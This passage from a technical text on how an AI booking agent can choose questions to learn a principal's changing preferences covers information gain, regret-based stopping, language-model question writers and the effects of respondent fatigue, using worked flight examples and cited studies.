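EIG(q) = H[p(y | q)] − Σ_k p_k H[p(y | k, q)].

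The first term measures how unpredictable the answer y is now. The second measures noise, which is how unpredictable y would still be if the agent knew the right explanation. A good question has an answer that the agent can't easily predict now but could if it knew the principal's preferences.

After the principal in the earlier example accepted an offer to save ten hours for $600, the agent gave a 42% chance that nothing had changed, 37% that the weight on time had doubled and 21% that money no longer counted because an employer was paying. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.52 bits. The agent now considers five possible questions.

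| Offer | Chance of accepting | Unpredictability (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save ten hours for $1,000 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Save ten hours for $600, again | 58% | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Save one hour for $600 | 13% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Save five hours for $200 | 72% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| A window seat instead of an aisle seat, at the same price | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

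The first offer is the best question, even though the agent expects a refusal. If the principal accepts, the probability that money no longer matters rises to 82%, and the entropy falls to 0.71 bits. If the principal refuses, that probability drops to almost zero, and the entropy falls to 1.03 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.95 bits, 0.57 less than at the start. The question about seats would teach the agent nothing about money or time, because both answers are equally likely under all three explanations.

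This score is closely related to the D-criterion. With a normal prior, a question's information gain in bits is roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the determinant of the agent's information. The question about flights A and B multiplied the determinant by 1.5, so its information gain was about 0.29 bits.

Economists have used the same loop to measure patience and attitudes to risk, in methods such as DEEP (Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences), which Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2013, and DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), developed by Stephanie Wang, Colin Camerer and others. In both, people choose between payments at different dates or between gambles, and each answer is used to pick the next question. DEEP starts from the distribution of preferences across people and favours questions expected to make the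 posterior peak more sharply around its most likely value, which resembles the D-criterion. DOSE works with a list of possible parameter values and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. Those parameters include how consistently the person chooses, so each answer can be given less weight if the person makes many errors. An agent could estimate its principal's error rate and adjust for it in the same way. Both methods keep the calculation manageable by using models with only a few parameters, and a flight model with two or three doubtful weights is about as small.

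### Questions nobody can answer

Robotics researchers faced the same problem in learning what people want a robot to do. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people two possible movements of a simulated car and asked which was better. Their method scored questions by volume removal. Each answer lowers the probability of every set of weights that made it unlikely, and the method looks for the question that will remove the most probability whichever answer the person gives.

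For a choice between two options, this guaranteed removal equals the probability of the less likely answer, so it can never exceed 50%. Only the seat question in the table above reaches that. Two identical flights would also score 50%, even though the principal could only guess and the agent would learn nothing. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this flaw and used expected information gain instead, which subtracts the noise in the person's answers. This also makes the questions easier to answer, since a person with definite preferences can usually tell the options apart.

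A rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is has the same flaw. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of a system learning someone's taste in films. The person's favourite ice cream is hard to predict, but knowing it wouldn't help the system recommend a film.

### Reducing uncertainty or avoiding regret

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, including uncertainty that won't affect any booking. Regret measures how much better off the principal would have been with the best option than with the one the agent chose. Suppose the next booking is between flight A, at $300 and 9 hours, and flight B, at $500 and 5 hours. Measured in hours, because money may no longer matter to this principal, the choice looks like this:

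- If nothing has changed, A is better by one hour.
- If the time weight has doubled, B is better by an hour and a half.
- If money no longer counts, B is better by four hours.

The agent would book B without asking. Its expected regret is the 42% chance that nothing has changed multiplied by one hour, or about 25 minutes. The five questions now rank very differently.

| Offer | Information gain (bits) | Regret avoided on this booking |
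|---|---|---|
| Save ten hours for $1,000 | 0.57 | None |
| Save ten hours for $600, again | 0.54 | 18 minutes |
| Save one hour for $600 | 0.32 | None |
| Save five hours for $200 | 0.13 | 3 minutes |
| Window or aisle seat | 0.00 | None |

The question with the highest information gain doesn't help here because no answer to it would change the booking. It mainly distinguishes a doubled time weight from an employer who pays, and the agent would book B in both cases. Even after a refusal, B stays slightly ahead. Repeating the $600 offer does help, because a second answer that contradicts the first would make the agent switch back to A. In practice, the agent should vary the trip slightly to avoid a repeated misreading.

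Choosing questions by expected regret means applying the value-of-information rule at every step. Like the V-criterion, it suits an agent that knows which bookings are coming. When the agent doesn't know, information gain is the better default, like the D-criterion. For example, learning that an employer pays will matter as soon as the principal has to choose between economy and business class. An agent can also use information gain to choose between questions that avoid about the same amount of regret.

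If the agent can't put reliable probabilities on the explanations, it can compare the bookings by their largest possible regret. Booking A could leave the principal four hours worse off and booking B at most one, so B is the cautious choice. The agent would then look for a question whose answer could reduce that worst case.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, propose a criterion between the two approaches. For every pair of options, it divides the estimated difference in utility by the standard error of that difference. It then selects data that would raise the lowest ratio, which belongs to the least certain comparison. In their tests on simulated data, the D-criterion was a doubtful choice for recovering a group's ranking, but they were choosing which person to ask for a full ranking, not which question to ask one person.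 Their criterion ignores stakes, as the V-criterion does.

### Language models as question writers

All the questions in the table are offers of time for money. A person in the agent's place might ask, "Does your employer pay for your flights now?" If the principal answers reliably, this question gives 0.73 bits of information, more than any of the offers. An agent choosing from a list of fares and durations wouldn't find this question, but a language model could easily write it.

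In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), Kunal Handa and colleagues combined a language model with a conventional statistical one. The language model produces the features that matter, and a linear Bradley–Terry model (the logit model for pairs) tracks their weights. Choudhury and colleagues consider this a good choice for well-bounded problems, as flight booking mostly is, but hard to extend to large, open-ended sets of options.

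In each round of BED-LLM, the language model lists hypotheses about what the person wants and removes any that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates the probability that someone matching each hypothesis would choose each answer. The program uses those probabilities to calculate each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest score.

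Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM mainly on 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify something hidden by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. They used six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a good question.

| How GPT-4o chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
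|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompted to reason first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Picked the question that split the hypotheses most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Picked the least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Judged for itself which candidate was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Used information gain, but kept conflicting hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

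Removing hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers matters most for animals and things. Language models often fail to take those answers into account. In one example, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male. GPT-4o also did much worse when it had to judge the same kind of candidates without the calculation.

The researchers also tested film preferences, which are closer to an agent's problem. A language model played 200 users with written taste profiles, and as each user it answered five multiple-choice questions and rated ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, but its lead was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing the question whose answer was least predictable did no better than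 plain prompting.

The filter could remove the true hypothesis when a real principal misreports a preference, because it rejects any hypothesis under which a recorded answer would be too unlikely. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, set the minimum probability at 20% in their version. If a principal misreports a preference 15% of the time, a mistaken answer has a probability of 15% under the true hypothesis, so the filter removes that hypothesis after one mistake. The polyhedral method fails in the same way. An agent should lower the weight of a hypothesis after a conflicting answer instead of deleting it.

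### Training a model to choose questions

BED-LLM is also slower than most principals would tolerate for questions about a flight, because it has to generate and score hypotheses before every question. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,376 seconds for a game of 20 Questions, which is about two minutes or more per question.

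Amortisation moves the calculation into training. The model plays many games and is rewarded for informative questions, so that it can later write a good one directly. Hartmann and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and rewarded them for the information gain of each question and for reaching the right answer quickly. The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, but raised the larger model's by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons.

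Kriz and colleagues trained the reasoning that comes before each question. They also replaced the small model's own estimates of how people would answer with probabilities from GPT-5 for a fixed list of 200 animals. The trained model took 39 seconds a game and beat both BED-LLM and the method of Hartmann and colleagues on most categories, including some it had not been trained on. Reasoning without this training had lowered the success rate in every category.

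They also trained versions on diseases and tested them on simulated medical interviews of five questions. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so either gain alone could be due to chance. Rewarding the model for the information gained over two questions instead of one helped a lot in a problem built so that the first question was useful only for interpreting the second, but it helped only a little in ordinary 20 Questions. An agent therefore probably loses little by planning one question at a time.

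None of this training used a principal's changing preferences. The closest test is in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), where an assistant had to learn how a new user likes answers written. Each task had 15 possible criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and users cared about two to four of them. The system learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asked the new user five questions, choosing them by information gain or by how uncertain each criterion was, and predicted the rest of the profile.

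The Bayesian system averaged 80.8 on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5. When two users answered a question differently, the Bayesian system asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model, which had mostly learned to ask a fixed list of questions. The Bayesian system had about 12,000 parameters, and the trained model had 8 billion.

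But most of that success didn't come from the choice of questions. An assistant that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored about 75.5, and the system did about as well with five adaptive questions as with six random ones. This suggests that a good prior and a sound update matter more for an agent than a clever selection rule. Saving one question out of six is still worthwhile if the principal has to answer it.

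All the users were simulated, and their preferences never changed. Bose and colleagues also found that when the users elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to refer to earlier statements the users had never made, and the simulator's replies treated these statements as real. A developer who trains a questioning agent by reinforcement learning against simulated users should check its questions against the actual conversation history.

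### What the model leaves out

A question can score well only if its answer would favour one of the explanations the agent is considering. In the flight example, none of the three explanations involves layovers, so asking about layovers would have an information gain of zero, even if the principal's real reason for the choice was that they dislike layovers.

Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list of only mammals, then asked it to guess animals of every kind. "Is it a mammal?" is normally an excellent question, but it earned almost no reward in training because the answer was always yes. The model did worse on other animals than a model with no training, and worse on mammals than a model trained on a mixed list.

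The same problem arises when the utility formula has the wrong form. Gosciak and colleagues mention a Honda study in which customers preferred sliding doors only on minivans, so no single part-worth for sliding doors could describe them. Yin, Gao and colleagues simulated the consequences for products with ten features in *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design* (2023). The standard models needed the fewest respondents to find the best product when utilities were sums of part-worths, but they did much worse when features interacted, and more data couldn't remove the bias.

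A neural network could learn the interactions, but it needed 2,000 to 4,000 respondents. Yin and colleagues' adaptive method needed fewer than 100, each answering ten questions. Even that is several hundred more answers than one principal will give, so an agent has to keep using a simple formula and watch for signs that it is wrong. The agent can reserve some probability for "something else has changed". If the principal's answers remain unlikely under every explanation on the list, that probability rises, and the agent should ask an open question instead of another trade-off.

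The order of questions can also bias the results of an adaptive method. Kriz and colleagues make the usual assumption that an answer depends on the person's preferences and the current question, but not on earlier questions. Suppose that a principal who has just seen the $1,000 offer finds $600 cheap, and that this raises the chance of accepting it from 12% to 30% when their preferences haven't changed. Accepting would then raise the odds of a doubled time weight about threefold instead of sevenfold, and an agent that ignored the effect would be too confident that the weight had doubled. A survey can average out the effect by showing different people the same questions in different orders, but a single principal sees only one order, which in an adaptive interview depends on their own earlier answers. Spreading the questions over separate bookings should weaken the influence of earlier offers.

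### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, such as the five in the study by Bose and colleagues. This limits the demand on the principal's time, but the agent may keep asking after it has learned enough. A second rule is to stop when the remaining entropy, or the information gain of the best remaining question, falls below a threshold. Under a third, the value-of-information rule, the agent stops when no question is expected to improve its decision enough to justify asking.

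The second and third rules can give different results. Suppose the agent repeats the $600 offer and the principal accepts again. The chance that nothing has changed falls to 9%, while the chance that the time weight has doubled is 56% and the chance that an employer is paying is 35%. The entropy is still 1.30 bits, not much below the initial 1.52, so under a rule based on uncertainty the agent would probably keep asking. But B is now ahead by more than two hours on average, and no single answer to any of the five questions would change the booking. Two refusals of the $600 offer in a row would change it, but they are so unlikely that asking would save only about three minutes on average. The agent should book B and wait until another day to find out who is paying.

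If the principal refuses the repeated offer instead, the agent switches to A. Making the same offer a third time would then save about four minutes on average. That may be just enough to justify a one-minute interruption, but not an interruption during a meeting.

Language models don't reliably judge when to stop asking questions. Hartmann and colleagues tested their models on medical interviews in which the model decided when to stop and answer. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a 36.1% rate of committing to a wrong answer and a 10.6% rate of continuing to ask when it already knew enough to be right. Training on 20 Questions changed these rates to 33.4% and 11.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training increased the rate of wrong answers from 20.7% to 22.2%. An agent built on a model like these would do better to calculate the value of another question, and to keep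 a fixed maximum number of questions in case the calculation is wrong.

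## Choices, written instructions or conversation

Most of the questions so far have asked the principal to choose between two flights that differ in price and time. Such questions are easy to answer and score, but the most informative question in the last example, "Does your employer pay for your flights now?", didn't ask for a choice between flights. An agent can ask in at least six ways, and each gives it a different kind of information.

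| Form | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "Flight A or flight B?" | Which side of one trade-off the principal is on |
| Rating | "How good is flight B, from 0 to 10?" | How much the principal likes it, on a private scale |
| Best and worst | "Which of these four flights is best, and which is worst?" | Most of a ranking |
| Importance | "How much does travel time matter to you?" | A rough weight |
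| Written instruction | "How should I choose your flights?" | The rules and limits that come to mind |
| Conversation | "What was wrong with the last booking?" | Reasons, including attributes the model lacks |

Ratings are the hardest of these to compare over time. The overview *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* argues that ratings wrongly treat utility as a quantity on a numerical scale. If a principal gave flight B a 7 in March and an 8 in September, the flight may suit them better now, or they may be in a better mood. The difference between two ratings from the same day is safer to use.

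Picking the best and worst of four flights settles five of the six possible comparisons, all but the order of the middle two. Picking only the best settles three. Either way, the principal has to read four itineraries. In another version, the respondent sees a single option and picks its best and worst features. Older people who struggle with ordinary choice tasks often manage this one, and an agent could use it to locate a problem ("What's the worst thing about this itinerary?"). But naming a flight's worst feature doesn't require a trade-off, so the answer doesn't show what the principal would give up to avoid it. Choice tasks do seem to make people weigh one thing against another. Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, asked 24 adults to think aloud while choosing between healthcare options and found clear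 evidence that they made such trade-offs.

A question about importance has no definite answer unless it gives a range. With the flight agent's old weights, a $200 difference in fare matters as much as a five-hour difference in travel time. If fares differ by $1,000, price matters five times as much as those five hours, even though the principal's weights haven't changed. The agent can avoid this problem by asking, "Which matters more on this trip, $200 or five hours?"

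When the options are clear, people can report fairly well how much weight they give each attribute. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants' reported weights had an average correlation of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study, with the weights fitted to their choices. Decision scientists had predicted less self-knowledge. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007), people ranked the attributes of digital cameras and then compared their importance in pairs. With twelve attributes, this method predicted people's top choices 35% to 52% better than adaptive conjoint analysis, an early polyhedral method and older direct questions. Direct questions are therefore worth considering when an agent has many attributes to check.

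### "Neither" and "no preference"

A choice task can include a third answer, "neither", which researchers call an opt-out. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) tested its effect on 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes. Each respondent chose between lifestyle programmes in nine tasks, once with an opt-out and once without. Just over a fifth opted out every time, and 23% never did.

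Some of them presumably didn't want either programme, but earlier research suggests that people also opt out to avoid a difficult trade-off, or because they would feel worse about a bad choice than about not choosing. Less educated respondents opted out more often. So did those who saw the opt-out tasks first, which suggests that practice made the choices easier.

When people who want neither option have to choose, they tend to pick at random or take the safest one, which adds noise. Veldwijk and colleagues found that respondents answered both versions of a task consistently 93% of the time, counting every opt-out as consistent. Since about 46% of answers were opt-outs, agreement among the rest was about 87%. That is higher than the 77% Clayton and colleagues found for repeated political choices, perhaps because it excludes people who liked neither option, though the topics and respondents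 also differed.

It is less clear whether forcing a choice distorts the weights. In the diabetes study, the attributes ranked in the same order of importance with and without the opt-out, but the amount people would pay for a particular exercise schedule differed. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* reports no significant differences. The review *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* warns that forced choices may overstate how willing patients are to accept harms or costs in return for benefits.

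For a booking agent, the bigger problem with a forced choice is that it reveals nothing about features the options share. If flights A and B both have a nine-hour layover, a principal who can't stand layovers still has to pick one, whereas answering "neither" would have shown the agent that something was wrong.

When a person opts out, their answer gives no information about how they trade one attribute against another, as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes. A dual-response question, the format used in *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, asks the person to choose first and then offers the opt-out, so it records both the trade-off and whether they want the option they chose. An agent booking a flight can ask "A or B?" and then "Shall I book it?" If the principal picks B but doesn't want to book it, the agent still has a comparison between price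 and time, and it knows to ask what is wrong with both flights.

Suppose the principal answers "no preference" only when two flights differ by less than $50 in overall value. If they give this answer when one flight costs $200 more but is five hours shorter, an hour is worth between $30 and $50 to them. If the agent had forced a choice, the answer would have been close to random. But people may also say "no preference" when they don't care about an attribute, don't understand it or want to get back to work. The agent would learn more from separate buttons for "about the same", "neither" and "I don't know" than from one button for all three.

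### Showing compared with telling

Ellis and Huang directly compared choices with written instructions. In the September 2026 version of their study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions. They then made 13 new choices, which agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

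| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Choices predicted better than prompts, but only by three percentage points. For an agent that needs to limit its questions, the more useful result is that two informative choices predicted as well as a whole prompt. Two choices between lotteries of similar value were enough, as were two from the set designed to detect departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

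The problem seems to be writing the instruction. Claude's prompts were about six times as long as the human ones and closed most of the gap. In a repeat of the test, GPT-5.4 did no better with its own prompts than with people's, but it reached 74% with Claude's. An agent could therefore draft the instruction from past choices and let the principal correct it, instead of asking the principal to write one from scratch.

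Choices worked better for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People whose choices departed more often from standard theory were harder to predict with either method, especially from their prompts. Among those for whom the method made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than chance, so an agent shouldn't simply ask its principal which method to use. It can use both to predict the next few bookings and see which does better.

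The choices and the prompt can also point to different answers. When they did, an agent given both followed the prompt 67% of the time on Claude and 49% on GPT-5.4. Such conflicts are likely after preferences drift. For example, a principal may have written "keep it cheap" last year but booked three fast, expensive flights since. Whether the agent follows the note or the bookings could then depend on its model.

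Lotteries are well suited to learning from choices. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, all shown on the screen, so no attribute can be missing. The new pairs were also close variants of the old ones, so an agent could often predict a choice from a similar earlier one. Flights differ in many more ways. Thirteen bookings may never include an overnight connection, but the instruction "never book me an overnight connection" covers every future case. However, a longer list of attributes also gives people more to forget when they write instructions. The lottery results show that people struggle to put their attitude to risk into words, but they don't show which method would work better for flights.

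### What conversation adds

A conversation can reveal a preference for an attribute that isn't in the model, unlike choices between known attributes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 questioned some of the 388 participants for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable or which email addresses a website should accept. It used open questions, yes-or-no questions or made-up examples for people to judge. Others wrote a prompt instead.

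The model's questions led to better predictions than people's own prompts in six of ten comparisons, and people found answering them no more demanding than writing prompts. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in all three subjects, though not always by a significant margin. The questions also raised points that people hadn't thought of. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with people's prompts than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

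Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, measured how many interactions one open question can save. In their simulated auctions, an agent bid for each buyer on combinations of six items, such as tablets and headphones. A value query asks what a combination is worth to the buyer. A demand query gives prices and asks whether the buyer is happy with a proposed combination or would prefer another. A classical method that used only these queries took ten interactions with each buyer to reach 75% of the best possible total value. A language model that also estimated the values of combinations it hadn't asked about took four interactions, or two when it asked one open question first.

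A hybrid agent began with the open question and switched to the classical method after ten rounds. For most of the process, it had a better estimate of the buyer's values than the purely classical agent, but the classical agent reached a perfect estimate about ten interactions sooner. The benefit of the open question may be overstated for real people, because language models played the buyers from written descriptions of their tastes and so could put those tastes into words perfectly.

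### Noticing that an attribute is missing

An agent needs some sign that it should ask an open question, and robotics researchers have used a poor fit between a person's corrections and the features the robot knows. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue that when a user physically corrects a robot's movements and its known features can't explain the correction, the robot should ask the person to teach it the missing one. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot estimates how well its known features explain the correction, and asks for a new feature if the estimate falls below a threshold. The flight agent can likewise ask an open question when the probability it reserves for "something else has changed" rises above a threshold. It should set that threshold with care, because a choice the user made carelessly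 also fits badly.

Next, the agent needs possible explanations for the change. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to list hidden preferences that might explain why a person's behaviour changed between two scenes, with a probability for each. An agent could give a language model the last booking the principal accepted and the first one they cancelled, and get back "dislikes long layovers" or "needs to be home by evening".

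Naming the preference in question seems to help people answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The robot had learned too little about one of four goals, such as keeping away from a laptop. New demonstrations improved what it learned when it named that goal in its request, but made its performance slightly worse on average when it just asked for more or first showed what it would do. Everyone knew all four goals beforehand and the robot always named the right one, so the study tests how to ask, not whether a robot can identify the poorly learned goal by itself.

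If the agent has no good candidates, it can eliminate attributes in groups. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a method that shows options differing on a block of attributes and lets the person answer that none of them matter, which removes the whole block. The method then splits the remaining blocks to find the attributes that matter before asking for comparisons to measure them. If one of eight attributes has changed, repeatedly halving the list finds it in three questions. An open question can find it in one, and can also reveal an attribute that wasn't on the list.

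### When there is no preference to measure yet

All these methods assume that the principal already has a preference and that a good question will bring it out. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this is often wrong. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say how much of it they want. The researchers borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

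- Search features need only a question. Most travellers can say what fare they would pay.
- Experience features need examples, such as an itinerary with a nine-hour layover.
- Credence features need an explanation. A traveller can't judge whether to put two flights on separate tickets without knowing who pays if the first one is late.

In a small study, 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, with the option of asking for examples or an explanation. Everyone used that option at least once. After seeing examples, they stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation in 75%. They needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features to clarify. The study didn't test whether the new preferences lasted or affected what people bought.

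The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the pair succeeds if the shopper picks the right item. The catalogues contain clothes, films and books.

None of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in any catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but the model and shopper succeeded only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 57.0% to 27.7% when a question alone was not enough for some features. On average, no model helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences, and none explained technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm what they had already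 said.

The models showed examples, but often described them using features the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with full catalogue entries, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A booking agent can apply this by listing the layover, the airport and the baggage rules when it shows a flight, even if the principal asked only about price.

CoShop tests the argument only in part. Each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and any preference they "form" is that item's value on the feature. The preference therefore exists before the conversation, but the shopper can't report it until the agent says the right thing. If real preferences are constructed, a person's preference could depend on which of two good explanations of a feature they heard, and there would be no earlier answer to check it against. CoShop's shoppers also never change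 their minds. Li and colleagues found no overall difference between the judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned and those of people who had only written a prompt, which suggests that five minutes of questions doesn't change people's judgments much. However, they compared groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

When an agent asks again about preferences, both views are probably right, but about different attributes. If a frequent flyer has traded money for time a hundred times, the agent can measure how much weight they give each. The same person may have no view on separate tickets, in which case their first answer about them is a new preference, not evidence of drift. The agent should add a new weight with a wide prior and leave the old ones alone. It should also explain separate tickets fairly, because its explanation can steer the answer.

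### A mixed sequence for the flight example

Suppose the agent books a cheap trip with a nine-hour layover, and the principal cancels it. The model has weights for money and total travel time but none for layovers. The agent first asks an open question, "What was wrong with that booking?", and the principal replies, "I can't sit in an airport for nine hours with a baby."

From this answer, the agent learns which attribute matters but not how much. It adds a weight for layover hours, on top of the $40 that any hour of travel costs, and considers four values equally likely, including zero in case the remark applied only to that trip. It then offers to cut the layover from nine hours to one for an extra $560. The trip would also be eight hours shorter, which is worth $320 under the old time weight, so the remaining $240 is for avoiding the layover, at $30 an hour. The principal accepts. The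 agent then raises the price to $720, which leaves $50 per layover hour, and the principal refuses.

| Extra cost of a layover hour | Before the choices | After accepting $560 | After refusing $720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| $20 | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| $40 | 25% | 34% | 42% |
| $60 | 25% | 46% | 25% |

The average is now about $37, so this principal would pay almost twice as much to avoid an hour in an airport as to avoid an hour in the air.

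A doubled time weight would explain both answers equally well, since eight hours at $80 come to $640, as do eight layover hours at $40 for the time plus $40 for the layover. An agent that had skipped the open question would probably have concluded that the time weight had doubled. It would then pay up to $400 to save five hours between two flights with the same layover, when the saving is worth only $200. To test for this, the agent can ask a third question about two such flights, offering to save five hours for $300. The principal refuses 73% of the time if an hour is still worth $40, and 27% of the time if it is worth $80. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds of the layover explanation over the doubled time weight by 2.7, adding to the evidence from what the principal said about the layover.

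At the end, the agent can tell the principal what it has inferred and ask for corrections. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with about 900 people, who made 20 choices between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. Some saw plain-language statements of what each choice implied about their preferences. They could remove or edit these statements. For moral dilemmas, removing wrong statements improved predictions by 4.5 percentage points and editing them by 2.3. For films, editing added 2.6 points and removing made no reliable difference. The corrections helped most when people had made only a few choices, and an agent usually has only a few to learn from.

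People preferred the corrected summary of their tastes even when it predicted no better, so if the principal agrees that layovers are twice as bad as flying, the agent shouldn't treat that agreement as strong evidence for that ratio. A disagreement is more useful because it shows which weight to ask about next.

If the principal can't say what was wrong, the agent can name likely causes or show two itineraries that differ in only one of them. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on a person whose preferences had changed, and one result from marketing research counts against it. Researchers first used direct questions to find each person's most important attributes, then measured those attributes with conjoint tasks. The direct questions alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference could be due to chance. For a single new attribute, "How much more would you pay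 to avoid a nine-hour layover?" might work as well as the first two choices.

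## How many questions to ask

Under the value-of-information rule, an agent stops asking when no further answer would be worth the interruption. That calculation assumes the fifteenth answer in a row is as good as the first. But people change as they answer, and four things happen at once:

1. The agent's estimates become more precise. If the errors are independent, four times as many answers halve the random error.
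2. The principal learns the task, such as where to find the price and how much flight times vary, and answers more consistently.
3. The principal gets tired and answers less consistently.
4. The principal finds a shortcut that works for the questionnaire, such as always picking the shorter flight.

Shortcuts are the hardest to detect because they produce consistent answers. If a principal always picks the shorter flight, the agent sees little response error, even though on a real trip the same person might check the fare first and then the airport.

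Suppose the agent can estimate what an hour is worth from one answer with a standard error of $40, and it averages the estimates from several answers. A shortcut biases each estimate $4 higher than the one before, so the first is unbiased, the second is $4 too high and the third is $8 too high.

| Questions | Random error | Average bias from the shortcut | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
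| 3 | $23 | $4 | $23 |
| 6 | $16 | $10 | $19 |
| 10 | $13 | $18 | $22 |
| 20 | $9 | $38 | $39 |

In this invented example, six questions work best. After 20, the estimate is about as bad as after one, but the agent believes it is accurate to within about $9.

### Where more answers stopped helping

Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, looked for this pattern in four studies. They examined how external validity, or how well measured preferences predict behaviour elsewhere, changes with each question.

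In the first study, 300 people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, in 16 questions followed immediately by nearly the same 16 again. The amounts and delays were hidden in boxes that opened under the mouse, which made it possible to track how people read the questions. People opened 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last, and increasingly compared a single attribute across the two options. Which attribute they compared depended partly on the display. Comparisons of delays increased more when the delays were shown in hours, and comparisons of amounts increased more when the delays were shown in days. People also chose the later payment less often when they saw hours, although the delays were the same. Their answers to the repeated questions were no less consistent towards the end, which suggests that they were taking shortcuts rather than answering at random.

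The next two studies used DEEP, the adaptive method for measuring patience, with 20 questions per person. The researchers re-estimated each person's patience after every answer and checked how well the estimate predicted other data about that person. In one study, 1,308 people also reported habits such as flossing, smoking and paying off credit cards, and made 12 other choices between payments. In the other study, the researchers used the estimates to predict the credit scores of 417 people.

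The fourth study reanalysed eye-tracking data from 70 people who made 20 choices, each between four Dell laptops with six attributes. They also chose once among six laptops, before or after the 20 choices. One participant, drawn at random, received a laptop they had chosen, so the choices had real consequences. From the first question to the last, the share of the information people looked at fell from 77% to 61%, and they concentrated on fewer attributes.

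| What the answers had to predict | Question after which prediction stopped improving | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Other choices between payments | 7 or 9 | Prediction got worse |
| Self-reported habits | 6 | No clear change |
| Credit scores | 7 or 10 | No clear change |
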